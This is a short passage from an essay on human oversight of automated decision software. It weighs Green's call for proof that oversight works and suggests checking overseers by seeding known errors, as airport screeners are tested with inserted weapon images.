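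Green and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would reject an overseer who has two minutes per case and gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software. They differ mainly on how often real organisations will provide better oversight, and Green wants proof before the system goes into use.

An organisation could get such proof by adding known errors to the cases its overseers review. Airport security software tests screeners this way, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to measure what share each screener catches. The organisation should also count how often its overseers overrule correct decisions, since an overseer who rejects everything would catch every error.
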